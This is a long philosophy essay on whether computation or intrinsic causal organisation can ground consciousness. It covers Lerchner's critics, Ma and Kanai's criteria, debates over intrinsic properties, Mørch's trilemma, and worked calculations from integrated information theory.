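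His argument about robots has a similar gap. He says that if running an algorithm on a chip produced experience, the chip's material alone would have to make it capable of consciousness, whichever algorithm it ran. But loading a different program changes the charges in the chip's memory, and these determine which transistors switch and when. Two chips of the same design running different programs differ physically, so a functionalist can say that only one is conscious.

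Conscious people did have to exist before anyone had the concept of computation, as the reordered chain says. The same is true of the concept of digestion, but animals had been digesting food for hundreds of millions of years before anyone had that concept. Lerchner would say that computation is a special case because it consists of symbols, and symbols must mean something to somebody. Computation defined that way does presuppose a mind. Functionalists can then give up the word "computation", as they could in reply to Searle, and say that experience depends on the pattern of causes inside the machine.

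The idea of a mapmaker also creates a difficulty for Lerchner. If dividing the world into discrete states always took a mapmaker, the first mapmaker would have needed another. He avoids this regress by saying that the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little reader inside the brain, and that the organism's metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states. So he allows that at least one kind of physical system can draw its own distinctions without an interpreter. He then needs a reason to deny that a machine can do so too, if its circuits sort voltages and act on the results. He can point out that engineers designed the machine and that it has no metabolism to maintain. Those differences may matter to experience, but the argument about symbols gives no reason to think so.

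### An argument with a long history

Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner but think his main claims are old. They trace these claims to Alfred Korzybski, who warned in 1933 that a map is not the territory, and to Searle's remark that a computer simulation of a rainstorm won't leave anyone drenched. They also discuss Luciano Floridi, who argued that we can describe any complex system at several levels of abstraction, and that at each level we observe only some of its features. Floridi was making a point about method. Lerchner goes further and infers that a system has no computational properties of its own.

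Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued in 1986 that what a computer does depends on human practices. They described "display hacks", programs that produce striking shapes when somebody treats the contents of memory cells as positions on a screen. One such program draws circles, although nobody had circles in mind when writing it. Bishop adds that the same chess program could play an opponent or control the colours of a strip of lights in an art gallery. These examples show that a program's purpose depends on its users, but they are weaker evidence that its structure does. The regularity was in the memory cells before people noticed the circles, because otherwise the screen would have shown a mess.

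Bishop and Nasuto cite *Abstract Platforms of Computation* (Spencer, Roesch and colleagues, 2013) for a more formal argument. They illustrate it with a gate that computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 0 volts does. This only relabels the voltages, which a functionalist can ignore. In a footnote, Bishop and Nasuto concede that more complex systems have fewer consistent readings, but they maintain that a system's computation always remains relative to a choice of logic values.

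The 2013 paper is mostly about what makes a physical system useful for computing, and the gate does not appear in it. Spencer and colleagues say that we compute by constraining a system that already has its own dynamics. A sundial, for instance, constrains light and shadow so that they show the time. Something outside the system has to give its states meaning, but the mapping must be honest in Copeland's sense, so a wall can't run a word processor.

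Spencer and colleagues add that the observer who supplies the mapping "need not be a human" and could be another machine or another layer of the same one. In a digital computer, one layer treats the flow of current as logical values, the next treats combinations of those values as stored digits, and so on up to letters and stories. If one layer can be another's observer, the observer doesn't have to be conscious, and Lerchner's circle doesn't arise. The paper therefore supports the claim that computation is relational, but not that it presupposes experience.

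### Is a pump made by its observers?

Defenders of the mechanistic account say that a computation belongs to a physical mechanism and isn't an abstraction separate from it. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the account is still committed to abstraction. If a brain and a chip can perform the same computation, the computation can't be identical to either, so it must be a type to which both belong. Types are abstract, and somebody has to decide which systems fall under them. Requiring a computational description to match the mechanism makes the type narrower, but no less abstract. They make the same objection to Kanai's view that consciousness depends on the right causal organisation, because that organisation is also a type.

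If this argument worked, it would also make pumps observer-relative. Living hearts, artificial hearts and bicycle pumps are made of different materials, so "pump" also names an abstract type. People chose to have a word for this type and could have defined it differently. But hearts moved blood before anyone had the word, and whether a particular device moves fluid isn't up to us. A system can have the features that put it in a group without any mind being involved, even though it takes a mind to decide which systems to group together.

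Bishop and Nasuto need this distinction for their own theory. They think consciousness depends on metabolism, through which a living system continually produces and maintains its own parts. Since cells differ in their chemistry, "a system that produces its own parts" is a type too. They also discuss *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts less and less when something disturbs it repeatedly. They say the chemical changes in its receptors are the learning itself, and that other processes may play the same role in other organisms. Functionalists similarly say that each instance of a computation is a particular physical process, and that different processes can be instances of the same computation.

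Bishop and Nasuto run into the same problem in answering Ron Chrisley, who thinks computation might be essential to a system's consciousness even if it isn't sufficient. A McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, since the driver also needs skill and a good pit crew, but the car can still be essential to a particular victory. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical car, driver and team win the race, and the description "McLaren" contributes nothing. They are right about the description, but this doesn't answer Chrisley's claim, which was about the car itself.

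Their other, better objection to Kanai is that two systems might have the same causal pattern although only one of them has anything at stake. Hunger matters to an animal because it will die without food, but nothing comparable need be true of a machine that copies the animal's causal pattern. This view is a serious rival to functionalism. They support it with mathematical work by Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that self-producing organisation is all or nothing, so nobody could achieve it by adding parts to a machine one at a time. Even if that is right, it shows only that organisms and machines differ, and we would still need evidence that experience depends on that difference.

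### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai think arguments like Lerchner's conflate interpretation with implementation. An observer interprets a system by calling a voltage "1" or a brain response "red". Implementation concerns how a system's states affect its later states, including what would happen if we disturbed them. Their intrinsic computational functionalism holds that if consciousness is computational, it depends on organisation that a system has regardless of what anyone calls its states. They do not try to prove that consciousness is computational.

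They separate three decisions that go into identifying a computation.

- **Labels.** Someone chooses names for the states, such as "1", "true" or "middle C". Ma and Kanai grant that labels are observer-relative, and that any theory on which experience depends on them fails.
- **Partitions.** Someone decides where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. A neuroscientist might describe the same cells by their firing rates or by their membrane voltages. These are choices, but experiments can show that a choice was bad.
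- **Grain.** Given a partition, there is a further question of how finely to divide the states. Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can answer it.

One way to select a grain is to maximise effective information, a measure associated with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. We set a system to one of its states at random, let it take a step, and measure how much we can learn from its new state about the state we chose. Suppose a system has eight states. Any of the first seven leads at random to one of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. On average, the new state gives us about 0.54 bits of information. If we treat the first seven states as one, the system has two states that each lead only to themselves, and the new state gives us one bit. The coarser description scores higher, and renaming the states wouldn't change either score.

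Ma and Kanai also state two criteria that any computational basis for consciousness must meet. C1 requires that the basis stay the same when we rename a system's variables without altering its dynamics. The angles of a triangle meet C1 because they don't change when we swap the names of the axes, but which side of a coin counts as the winning side does not. C2 requires several variables that constrain one another, and their organisation must be evident in how the system responds to interventions. A strip of two metals that bends when heated passes C1 and responds reliably to interventions, but fails C2 because, described simply, it has only one variable.

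### Four test cases

Ma and Kanai first apply the criteria to a small Hopfield network, in which every node influences the others and the connections store a few patterns. If the network starts close to one of these patterns, it settles into it. Renaming the nodes doesn't change which patterns are stored, so the network passes C1. If we flip a node, the others either correct it or carry the whole network into a different pattern, so the network also passes C2. Ma and Kanai don't consider the network a plausible candidate for consciousness, because the criteria are necessary but not sufficient. For example, the network has no model of itself.

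A lookup table could give the same outputs as the network, but it fails C2. Its entries don't constrain one another, so changing one doesn't trigger a correction or a shift to another pattern.

They also judge that a standard transformer chatbot fails C2 from one session to the next, because its internal activations are temporary and what lasts is in the conversation text, an external memory or the fixed weights. Within a conversation, however, what the model has written affects what it writes next, so there is a loop through the stored text. Whether the loop belongs to the system depends on whether we count the stored text as part of the system. That is a decision about the system's boundary, which Ma and Kanai class with partitions.

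Their last case is Beautiful Loop, a theory of consciousness based on active inference, the idea that a system updates its beliefs and chooses its actions so as to minimise surprise. The theory requires a unified model of the world, competition over what enters that model, and beliefs that the system shares recursively among its parts. Lerchner cites work on such loops as an example of the error he attacks. Ma and Kanai think interventions could test whether a particular system has the competition and sharing that C2 calls for. For example, a system would fail if an outside scheduler dictated which beliefs won. They find C1 harder to assess, because a modeller decided to describe the machine's registers as beliefs, and the registers change in the same way whatever we call them. The system would pass only if its own dynamics supported the division into beliefs, and they leave open whether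 any existing system meets that standard.

### Where the facts run out

Ma and Kanai reply that the melody paradox involves only labels, which is right about the share prices. But Lerchner also says that the voltages could be read as noise with a finer or coarser set of symbols, which would regroup them. He could therefore say that choosing a partition is just choosing another alphabet. Ma and Kanai answer that a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because it leads to predictions that may fail.

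Shagrir's gate with three voltage ranges shows that they are partly right. If we put the threshold at 4 volts, inputs of 7 volts and inputs of 4.5 volts both count as 1. But two 7-volt inputs produce an output above 5 volts, which counts as 1, while two 4.5-volt inputs might produce 3 volts, which counts as 0. Because the same input digits can produce different output digits, this threshold doesn't give us a computation. Kanai and Ma (2026) make this a formal condition in a companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. The group a state belongs to, together with the input and any intervention, must determine the group of the next state. A threshold of 4 volts violates this condition however we label the groups.

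However, the 5-volt threshold for the AND reading and the 2.5-volt threshold for the OR reading both satisfy this condition. Someone who knew the output for every pair of inputs would still have two good partitions and nothing left to measure.

Effective information doesn't distinguish the two readings either, since the output gives us about 0.81 bits on both if we set the digits at random. If we keep all three ranges apart and set each input to one of them at random, it gives us about 0.99 bits. Choosing the description with the most effective information therefore leads to the three-valued one, which Shagrir thought an ad hoc choice for a theory of minds. Ma and Kanai also acknowledge that other measures might pick out other grains, and that the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

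They expect evidence to constrain such choices. For example, some theories link consciousness to the back of the cortex and others to the front, and they predict different brain activity when a person's experience changes. Researchers can usually check these predictions against what people report, but they have no trusted report to check against for a logic gate or a machine whose consciousness is in dispute.

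This leaves a gap in our knowledge, but it doesn't follow that an interpreter creates the computation. Kanai and Ma allow that one system might support experience at several grains at once. On that view, both readings of the gate are real and nobody has to choose between them, although the theory may then imply more minds than we expected. Chalmers similarly accepted that one computer might have two minds.

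Contrived partitions are a bigger threat. The variables in Sutter and colleagues' theorem about neural networks seem to meet the condition that each group determine the next. Kanai and Ma would exclude them by counting only "admissible" interventions, those that belong to the system's physical organisation. But they also say a system's real units may be mixtures of hardware elements, and they give no test for telling a real mixture from a contrived one. They seem to need a standard of simplicity or naturalness as well.

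### Simulated leaves and simulated sums

Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A simulation manipulates physical tokens so that they track the relations among our concepts, while an instance reproduces the physical dynamics of the process. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. Bishop and Nasuto treat this as a matter of identity. A simulated storm is a pattern of voltages in silicon, and adding detail won't turn it into the moving air and water that a storm is.

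But a computer that simulates a pocket calculator does produce real sums. The artificial heart in Lerchner's own example really pumps blood, but it doesn't release hormones as a living heart does. So the question is whether experience is more like the pumping or more like the hormones. Ma and Kanai say photosynthesis can't settle this, because making glucose obviously requires certain chemistry and we don't know whether having an experience does.

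Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations between a machine and a brain. The machine simulates the brain if someone interprets its states as representing the brain's. It implements the brain's computation if some mapping preserves the transitions across all relevant inputs and disturbances. It intrinsically realises that computation if the groups of states in the mapping are also real causal distinctions in the machine. It duplicates the brain if it also has the same physical constitution. They hold that if consciousness is computational, it requires only intrinsic realisation. A machine can simulate a brain and realise its organisation at the same time, so calling it a simulation doesn't tell us whether it is conscious.

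They illustrate realisation with a system of two variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the value y had, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and an outside input was 1, and 0 otherwise. The system's output is x. A computer with one register for x and another for y, updated by these rules, realises the system. If we hold the y register at 0 for a while, the output changes as it would if y were held at 0 in the system. A table that lists the correct output for every history of inputs gives the same outputs when left alone, but it need not contain anything we could hold at 0 to the same effect.

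Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, any machine that realises the organisation of a conscious brain is conscious in the same way. They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The theorem is mainly useful for locating the disagreement, because a critic who denies that such a machine is conscious has to name something that matters to consciousness and that the machine lacks. Bishop and Nasuto name metabolism, so the theorem doesn't refute them.

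Lerchner also appeals to metabolism when he discusses Chalmers's argument about replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips. A chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals leaves out its chemistry and its ties to the rest of the body, so he says that the person's qualia don't mysteriously fade, because the replacement has removed what they depended on. This doesn't explain what the person experiences halfway through, which was the point of Chalmers's argument. Someone who holds a metabolic theory might be able to defend fading or a sudden loss, but would have to explain what a neuron's metabolism contributes to seeing red.

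## What does it mean to demand that consciousness be intrinsic?

Ma and Kanai call their functionalism "intrinsic" because it ties consciousness to organisation that a system has regardless of what anyone calls its states. Metaphysicians use a stricter standard, on which a property is intrinsic only if a perfect copy of the thing would have it in any surroundings, and there is a well-known argument that consciousness itself isn't intrinsic in this sense. Showing that computation fails the stricter standard therefore doesn't show that it depends on an observer.

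### Three demands

The objection about rocks requires only that consciousness not depend on anyone's interpretation. Two jackets on a lawn are goalposts only while the players treat them as goalposts, so being a goalpost depends on interpretation. The Moon, however, would be Earth's only moon even if nobody had ever seen it, so being a planet's only moon does not depend on interpretation.

Ma and Kanai's criterion C1 also requires a property to survive a change of names. In the system of three lamps, the pattern 000 always leads to itself, and the other seven patterns form a loop. If we call a lit lamp 0 and a dark one 1, there is still exactly one pattern that never changes, so this property passes. The property "the pattern that never changes contains no 1s" fails, because under the new names that pattern is 111.

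People supply names, so a property that doesn't depend on interpretation will survive renaming. But a property can survive renaming and still depend on an interpreter, for example on where someone sets the threshold in Shagrir's gate. Ma and Kanai accept this limit and describe C1 as a filter against dependence on labels, not a full account of intrinsicness.

The metaphysician's test for whether a property is intrinsic comes from David Lewis. *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (Sider, 2003) explains it in terms of duplicates, which are things whose parts have the same fundamental properties and stand in the same fundamental relations. A property is intrinsic if no two duplicates could differ in it, even in different possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight as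 an extrinsic one. Being a planet's only moon is also extrinsic, since a perfect duplicate of the Moon orbiting Mars would not be the only moon there, because Mars has Phobos and Deimos. So a property can be independent of every observer without being intrinsic.

A property can pass Lewis's test and still have outside causes. A person in a room without oxygen soon loses consciousness, but only because the lack of oxygen damages the brain. Mørch (2019) points out in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* that if a miracle kept the brain unaffected, the person would presumably stay conscious. The test also allows relations among a thing's own parts. Most people have legs that are longer than their arms, and their duplicates would too. The organisation of a brain or a chip can therefore be intrinsic to it.

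In *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, Lewtas (2014) applies a stricter standard. Lewtas argues that physicalism is false because everything physical is extrinsic, while consciousness is at least partly intrinsic. If this argument works, it counts against neurons as much as against chips.

### Why make the demand?

People with toothaches are certain of them without having to find out whether anyone is interpreting their brains. Mørch quotes the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues, who appeal to Descartes and say that experience "exists for myself, from my own intrinsic perspective". She replies that existing for oneself is a relation a thing has to itself, and that a thing with this relation can still depend on other things.

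One could argue that consciousness must be intrinsic because we can be certain of our own pain. If a change in the surroundings could end a toothache without affecting the brain, it seems that the patient would have to check the surroundings to be sure of being in pain. Weatherson's *Humeans Aren't Out of Their Minds* criticises a similar inference about causes. On some theories, whether one event causes another depends partly on what happens elsewhere in the universe. We know that Booth's shot caused Lincoln's death without having looked beyond Earth, but this doesn't prove that the shot would have been the cause on every possible duplicate of Earth. We may know that we don't live in one of the odd universes where it wouldn't have been. This reply is less convincing about pain, because the patient's certainty doesn't seem to rest on any assumption about the universe.

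The regress argument is more precise. Suppose Ann is conscious only because Bob interprets what happens in her brain. If interpreting takes a conscious mind, Bob must be conscious too, so someone must interpret him. The series can't go on forever, because there aren't enough people. If Ann interprets Bob, each has to be conscious before the other can be. If the series ends with someone who is conscious without an interpreter, consciousness doesn't always depend on interpretation. Money avoids this problem because people can have attitudes to pieces of paper before any paper is money.

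The regress doesn't arise for someone who thinks an unconscious machine can be an interpreter, as Spencer and colleagues allow. But they have to accept that a patient's pain might stop because a machine in another building had changed its code. Even where the regress argument works, it supports only the demand that consciousness not depend on an interpreter. The series of interpreters could end with someone whose consciousness depended on their surroundings, as long as those surroundings didn't have to include an interpreter.

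Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, give a scientific reason for requiring consciousness to be intrinsic. Newton showed that the same laws hold on Earth and in the heavens, and they think a theory of consciousness should be equally general. Given a full description of how any system changes over time, whether a brain, a hurricane or a computer, the theory should tell us whether the system is conscious. They call this universality. A theory can't be universal if applying it requires a judgement call, so they require the property that determines whether a system is conscious to be intrinsic, meaning independent of external interpretation.

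Feedback within a system meets Kanai and Fujisawa's requirement, but higher-order representation does not yet. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the system represents that state to itself. But if any function of a state counts as a representation of it, then each layer of a neural network represents the layer before, and these theories would count far too many systems as conscious. Kanai and Fujisawa think a stricter definition of representation could solve this. They also accept that some theories need not be universal, such as one that only predicts whether patients under anaesthesia feel pain.

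A universal theory need not pass Lewis's test. It could imply that a system is conscious unless it is part of a larger conscious system. We could still use such a theory to determine whether any given system is conscious, provided we had described the system's surroundings. Kanai and Fujisawa count integrated information theory as universal, although its exclusion postulate is roughly this kind of rule.

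### A person minus one atom

The main argument against requiring consciousness to pass Lewis's test comes from Merricks (1998), *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, where it supported a different conclusion. Merricks takes consciousness to be intrinsic and points out that a conscious being could be the only thing in existence. Someone who believes that nothing else exists is surely wrong, but the belief is coherent, whereas nothing could be three feet from a dog in a universe without dogs.

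Merricks then imagines that one atom in a woman's finger vanishes. In the first instant afterwards, before the remaining atoms have reacted, they make up a conscious person. Just before that, the same atoms had the same properties and the same arrangement. If they already made up an object, it was an atom-for-atom duplicate of the person who exists afterwards. So if a thing's atoms and their arrangement fix whether it is conscious, both this object and the whole woman were conscious. The same is true of the object that leaves out a different atom, and a human body has more than 10^27 atoms. Yet only one person was sitting in her chair. Merricks concludes that atoms and their arrangement don't fix whether a thing is conscious.

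The same problem seems to arise even if fingers are irrelevant because only the brain is conscious. In *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*, Cutter counts the whole brain minus one neuron among the parts that might be conscious. People lose neurons without losing consciousness, so an intact brain seems to contain billions of slightly smaller brains that could each support a mind on their own.

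Sider keeps the idea that atoms fix everything but denies that consciousness is intrinsic. He compares being conscious to being a house. All of a house except one window would be a house if the window had never existed, but while the window is there, we count only one house. He calls such properties maximal, meaning roughly that large parts of a thing with the property don't have it themselves. Similarly, we don't call portions of a boulder rocks while they are embedded in it, even though many are atom-for-atom duplicates of rocks elsewhere.

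The woman minus one atom has a working brain and behaves just as she does. Sider thinks our only reason not to count it as conscious is that it is part of something larger that we already count as conscious. If everything else disappeared, it would presumably be conscious. So one duplicate can be conscious while another is not. The boulder example also casts doubt on Merricks's point about existing alone, because a rock could be the only thing in the universe even though being a rock is extrinsic.

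Sider agrees that one atom in a finger can't make the difference between a rich mental life and no consciousness at all. So he introduces the word "conscious*" for anything that meets all the internal requirements for consciousness. The woman minus one atom is conscious* whether or not the atom is attached.

In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks (2003) replies that calling the extra beings conscious* rather than conscious only relabels them. If countless beings have all the woman's feelings, some of them won't survive her next haircut, so getting one begins to look like murder. She also can't tell by introspection whether she is conscious or merely conscious*. Sider answers that these beings share a brain and think the same thoughts, so their experiences aren't separate in any objectionable way.

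Merricks seems right that the new word doesn't reduce the number of beings with feelings, and this limits what Sider's argument can show about experience. If there is something it is like to be each of the conscious* beings, then conscious* is the property that matters, and it is intrinsic. Sider mentions a version of his view on which being conscious is intrinsic and only being *a conscious being* is maximal, but he finds the difference between the two versions "underwhelming". The atom-by-atom argument therefore threatens the strict demand about experience only if being part of something larger can take experience away.

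### Mørch's trilemma

Integrated information theory implies that it can, and Mørch argues that nearly every other theory has a similar problem. She lists three claims that can't all be true:

1. Consciousness is intrinsic.
2. Conscious systems don't overlap with other conscious systems.
3. More fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

Global workspace theory attributes consciousness to a structure that makes information available to many processes across the brain. If we leave out one neuron, the rest is usually still a workspace, so the theory implies overlapping conscious subjects. A defender of the theory can avoid this by counting only the largest workspace as conscious. But being the largest is not intrinsic to a workspace, because it depends on what other workspaces exist, just as being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. Two overlapping workspaces might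 also tie for largest.

Mørch allows a few exceptions. A theory could require a workspace of some exact size. Merricks likewise notes that having an exact mass is intrinsic, although no large part of an object has the same mass as the whole. But brains differ too much for an exact size to be plausible. A theory could also count only the smallest workspace, since being the smallest depends on nothing outside the workspace. Then a child's consciousness would typically not grow with the child's brain, because the original small workspace would remain inside the larger one.

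For integrated information theory, Mørch favours giving up the third claim. On what she calls the fusion view, particles have very simple experiences or something similar, and under certain conditions a law of nature blends these into a single larger experience that replaces them. The conditions can involve the surroundings even if the resulting experience is intrinsic. Merricks (1998), in *On Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic*, gives the example of a flame changing the shape of a nearby snowball, where the cause is external but the effect is intrinsic. The fusion view requires extra fundamental laws and something like experience in particles.

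In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) objects that this still fails a test like Lewis's. Suppose two physically identical systems receive identical signals, but one of them is inside a larger system that prevents it from having its own experience, so only the other is conscious. Mørch could answer that the two aren't perfect duplicates, because one has a fundamental property, its experience, that the other lacks. But if duplicates must already match in experience, we can't use Lewis's test to decide which physical systems are conscious.

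Blackmon would give up the second claim and accept that a brain contains many overlapping subjects. Computational functionalists may have to accept this anyway, because a brain also implements simpler versions of the same computation.

### Depending on the rest of the world

Functionalists have another reason to be careful with Lewis's test. They define computation in terms of causation, which may be extrinsic. If one event causes another only because events like the first are regularly followed by events like the second, then what one transistor does to the next depends partly on what happens elsewhere. John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that causation can't be like this, because any duplicate of the region containing his body would contain someone with his conscious life, and a conscious life requires causation.

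Weatherson answers that a thing can have an extrinsic property because of its own intrinsic nature. Containing an uncle is extrinsic, since a man in a house may be an uncle only because his brother has children elsewhere. But any duplicate of the whole Earth, including its history, would contain uncles. In the same way, every duplicate of a body could contain the same causes, because its billions of billions of particles behave regularly enough to support local laws. A functionalist could presumably say the same about a complex machine.

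Weatherson also doubts that duplicates must share a conscious life. In his example, Tweedledee faces a symmetrical landscape and has a feeling of symmetry. Tweedledum contains a duplicate of Tweedledee plus extra cells that sense magnetic fields, and when these cells detect a disturbance on his left, the feeling is spoiled. If a feeling of symmetry depends on having no further feelings, it is partly extrinsic. Weatherson calls this suggestion speculative. Someone could reply that the feeling is a separate response in Tweedledee's brain, which the duplicate inside Tweedledum would still have.

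Externalists hold that what a mental state is about depends on history or environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* describes a person whose duplicate lives where people use "arthritis" for other conditions as well as inflamed joints. The two are alike inside but seem to have different thoughts when they think about "arthritis". The content of thoughts therefore fails the strict demand. It also comes close to failing the demand about interpretation, because the difference depends on how a community uses a word. But changing how a community uses the word "toothache" can't cure a toothache, and Merricks deliberately excludes this kind of content from what he means by "being conscious".

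Some externalists extend their view to experience. Sider cites Fred Dretske, and Weatherson says that both Dretske and Lewis held that what an experience is like depends partly on what kind of thing has it. So Lewis apparently did not think that every feature of experience had to pass his own test.

Theories on which experience depends on history or the natural environment fail the strict demand but can meet the other two. What happened to an animal's ancestors doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the animal, and renaming the animal's brain states doesn't change it. The same applies to the proposal that a circuit's motor determines whether the circuit has a toothache. That proposal is hard to believe, but it doesn't make the toothache observer-relative.

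Universality may be harder to achieve for theories that require a conscious system to have a particular history. A table of how a system's states follow one another doesn't include how the system came to exist, so under such a theory the table alone wouldn't be enough to determine whether the system is conscious. The theory's defenders would have to add the history to the description. Similarly, Kanai and Fujisawa allow that a theory restricting consciousness to biological neurons can be universal if it gives clear criteria for what counts as a neuron.

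## Does integrated information theory meet the demand?

Integrated information theory makes intrinsicness a condition for consciousness and offers a way to calculate whether a system meets it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times with colleagues. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa et al., 2022), published in PLOS Computational Biology in 2023, sets out the current version.

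Proponents of integrated information theory begin with five features that they think every possible experience has. An experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits and has an internal structure. From each feature they infer a requirement, called a postulate, that a physical system must meet to be conscious. The postulate for the first feature is that the system must make a difference to itself.

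In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) explain that by "intrinsic" they mean "for itself", which isn't the sense in which mass is intrinsic. They think physical things have no properties beyond what we could discover by observing and manipulating them.

### What a system does to itself

The calculation starts with a table of probabilities. For every state in which we could put a system's units, such as neurons or logic gates, the table gives the probability of each possible next state. Like Chalmers's strong conditionals, the table covers states the system may never enter. To assess a candidate set of units, we hold everything outside the set in its current state.

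We then work out what the set's present state specifies about its next state. If a particular next state has probability p given the present state, and average probability q over all the states the set could be in, weighted equally, then the present state's effect on it is p × log2(p/q). The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above q, and multiplying by p lowers the result when the set spreads its influence over many outcomes. We keep the next state with the highest value, and do the same for the set's previous state.

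Next, we cut the set into parts by replacing some of the connections between them with random noise. If a cut lowers the probability of the chosen next state from p to r, the loss is p × log2(p/r). We find the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could affect, and take the lower of the losses for the past and the future. The result is the set's integrated information, φ, measured in ibits.

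Many overlapping sets of units may score above zero. Under the exclusion postulate, only the highest-scoring set, which Albantakis and colleagues call a complex, is conscious. They apply the same rule to grain, so only the combination of units, time steps and states with the highest φ counts. The units might be molecules, neurons or brain regions, the time steps might be milliseconds or minutes, and the states might be "firing" and "silent" or a count of spikes.

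Once we have found a complex, a second calculation lists what each of its subsets specifies about the others and how these specifications overlap. According to the theory, the resulting structure is identical to the experience, and the sum of its values, Φ, is the amount of consciousness, whereas φ determines whether a set of units is conscious at all.

Exclusion makes a set's consciousness depend partly on what surrounds it, so Mørch thinks the theory conflicts with its own requirement of intrinsicness. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, reply that intrinsicness requires only that experience not depend on an outside observer's point of view. On this reading, the theory can fail Lewis's test and still avoid making consciousness observer-relative.

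### A chain and a pair

Suppose two systems each have two units, A and B, that can be 0 or 1. In the first system, a one-way chain, B copies A at every step while A becomes 0 or 1 at random. In the second, a recurrent pair, each unit copies the other at every step. Both systems are now in the state A = 1, B = 0.

The pair is certain to go to A = 0, B = 1. The chain is certain to have B = 1 next, but A could be 0 or 1, so we can take A = 1, B = 1 as its next state. In the table, "loss" is p × log2(p/r) for each cut.

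| Connection replaced by noise | Chain: probability of next state | Chain: loss | Pair: probability of next state | Pair: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | – | 1 | – |
| A to B | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 2 |

The chain scores zero because B does not affect A, so cutting the connection from B to A changes nothing. Any network whose signals travel in only one direction scores zero for the same reason, however large it is. Each part of a conscious system must be able to affect the rest and be affected by it.

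Each cut to the pair loses one ibit per connection severed, so the three cuts tie. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest total loss, which gives the pair a score of 2 ibits. The calculation for the past gives the same result, since only A = 0, B = 1 leads to the present state. So according to the theory, two units that copy each other are conscious, though other theories also have trouble with networks this small.

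A high φ doesn't guarantee a rich experience. Albantakis and colleagues describe a ring of six slightly unreliable units, each of which copies the one before it. The ring has a φ of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. Their lattice of six units with different patterns of inputs and outputs has a Φ of 6,747.

### Rocks, counters and simulated brains

This calculation doesn't depend on which program we say a system runs. We can match a rock's states to those of a traffic light or a person with a toothache, but the match doesn't change what the rock would do if we intervened on its parts, so it doesn't affect the score. Putnam's construction also implied that a brain runs the computations for every experience at once. Under integrated information theory, each complex has one structure, and so one experience *rather than* another.

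In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) infer that a heap of sand isn't conscious. But its parts might be conscious. Barrett and colleagues explain that, according to the theory, every bit of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any time. Most complexes would have almost no content, and Tononi has called them "ontological dust". Barrett and colleagues don't think this counts against the theory. They suggest that people who dislike the result could call the dust "proto-conscious", but this only changes the label, as with Sider's "conscious*".

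The theory also distinguishes between systems that behave alike. Albantakis and colleagues compare three devices that open a tollgate after eight coins. Each has three on-off units and steps through eight overall states in the same order, but the units influence one another differently. In one state, the first device has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third isn't a single complex, because one of its units affects the other two but they don't affect it.

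A computational functionalist could accept this result. The devices match only if we treat each overall state as undivided. Described as combinatorial-state automata, they carry out different computations, because their components follow different rules.

A result about simulation is harder to reconcile with functionalism. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of functionally equivalent systems, one of which is a basic stored-program computer that simulates the other. Tononi and colleagues report an example in which a computer with 117 logic gates simulates a system with four, and the computer as a whole scores zero for integrated information. Findlay and colleagues show that the two systems can differ in experience whatever function the computer simulates. They conclude that a computer could reproduce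 our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences.

Tononi and Koch had expected large computers to score poorly because each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others. They suspected that the hardware would break down into many tiny complexes, whatever software it ran. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that an artificial brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious as we are, so the objection isn't to silicon itself.

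Kanai and Ma would disagree about any of these computers that intrinsically realises the brain's organisation. Integrated information theory considers large groups of transistors as possible units, but they count only if they score higher than every overlapping alternative. A defender of Kanai and Ma could grant that the transistors form tiny complexes and ask why that should stop the larger organisation from being conscious too. The answer has to come from the exclusion postulate. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but say that, unlike the theory's other starting points, it isn't obvious from introspection.

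The theory also gives a definite answer to Maudlin's puzzle about idle machinery. Albantakis and colleagues compare two cases of a five-unit network in which the same units are on and off. In the first, one of the off units is inactive but could have switched on. All five units then form the complex, with a Φ above 10. In the second, that unit is permanently fixed in the off position, so only four units remain in the complex and Φ falls to 3.31. They also predict that changing the strength of connections in a brain should change experience even if the brain's activity stays the same. They therefore reject Maudlin's supervenience thesis.

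### The conscious grid

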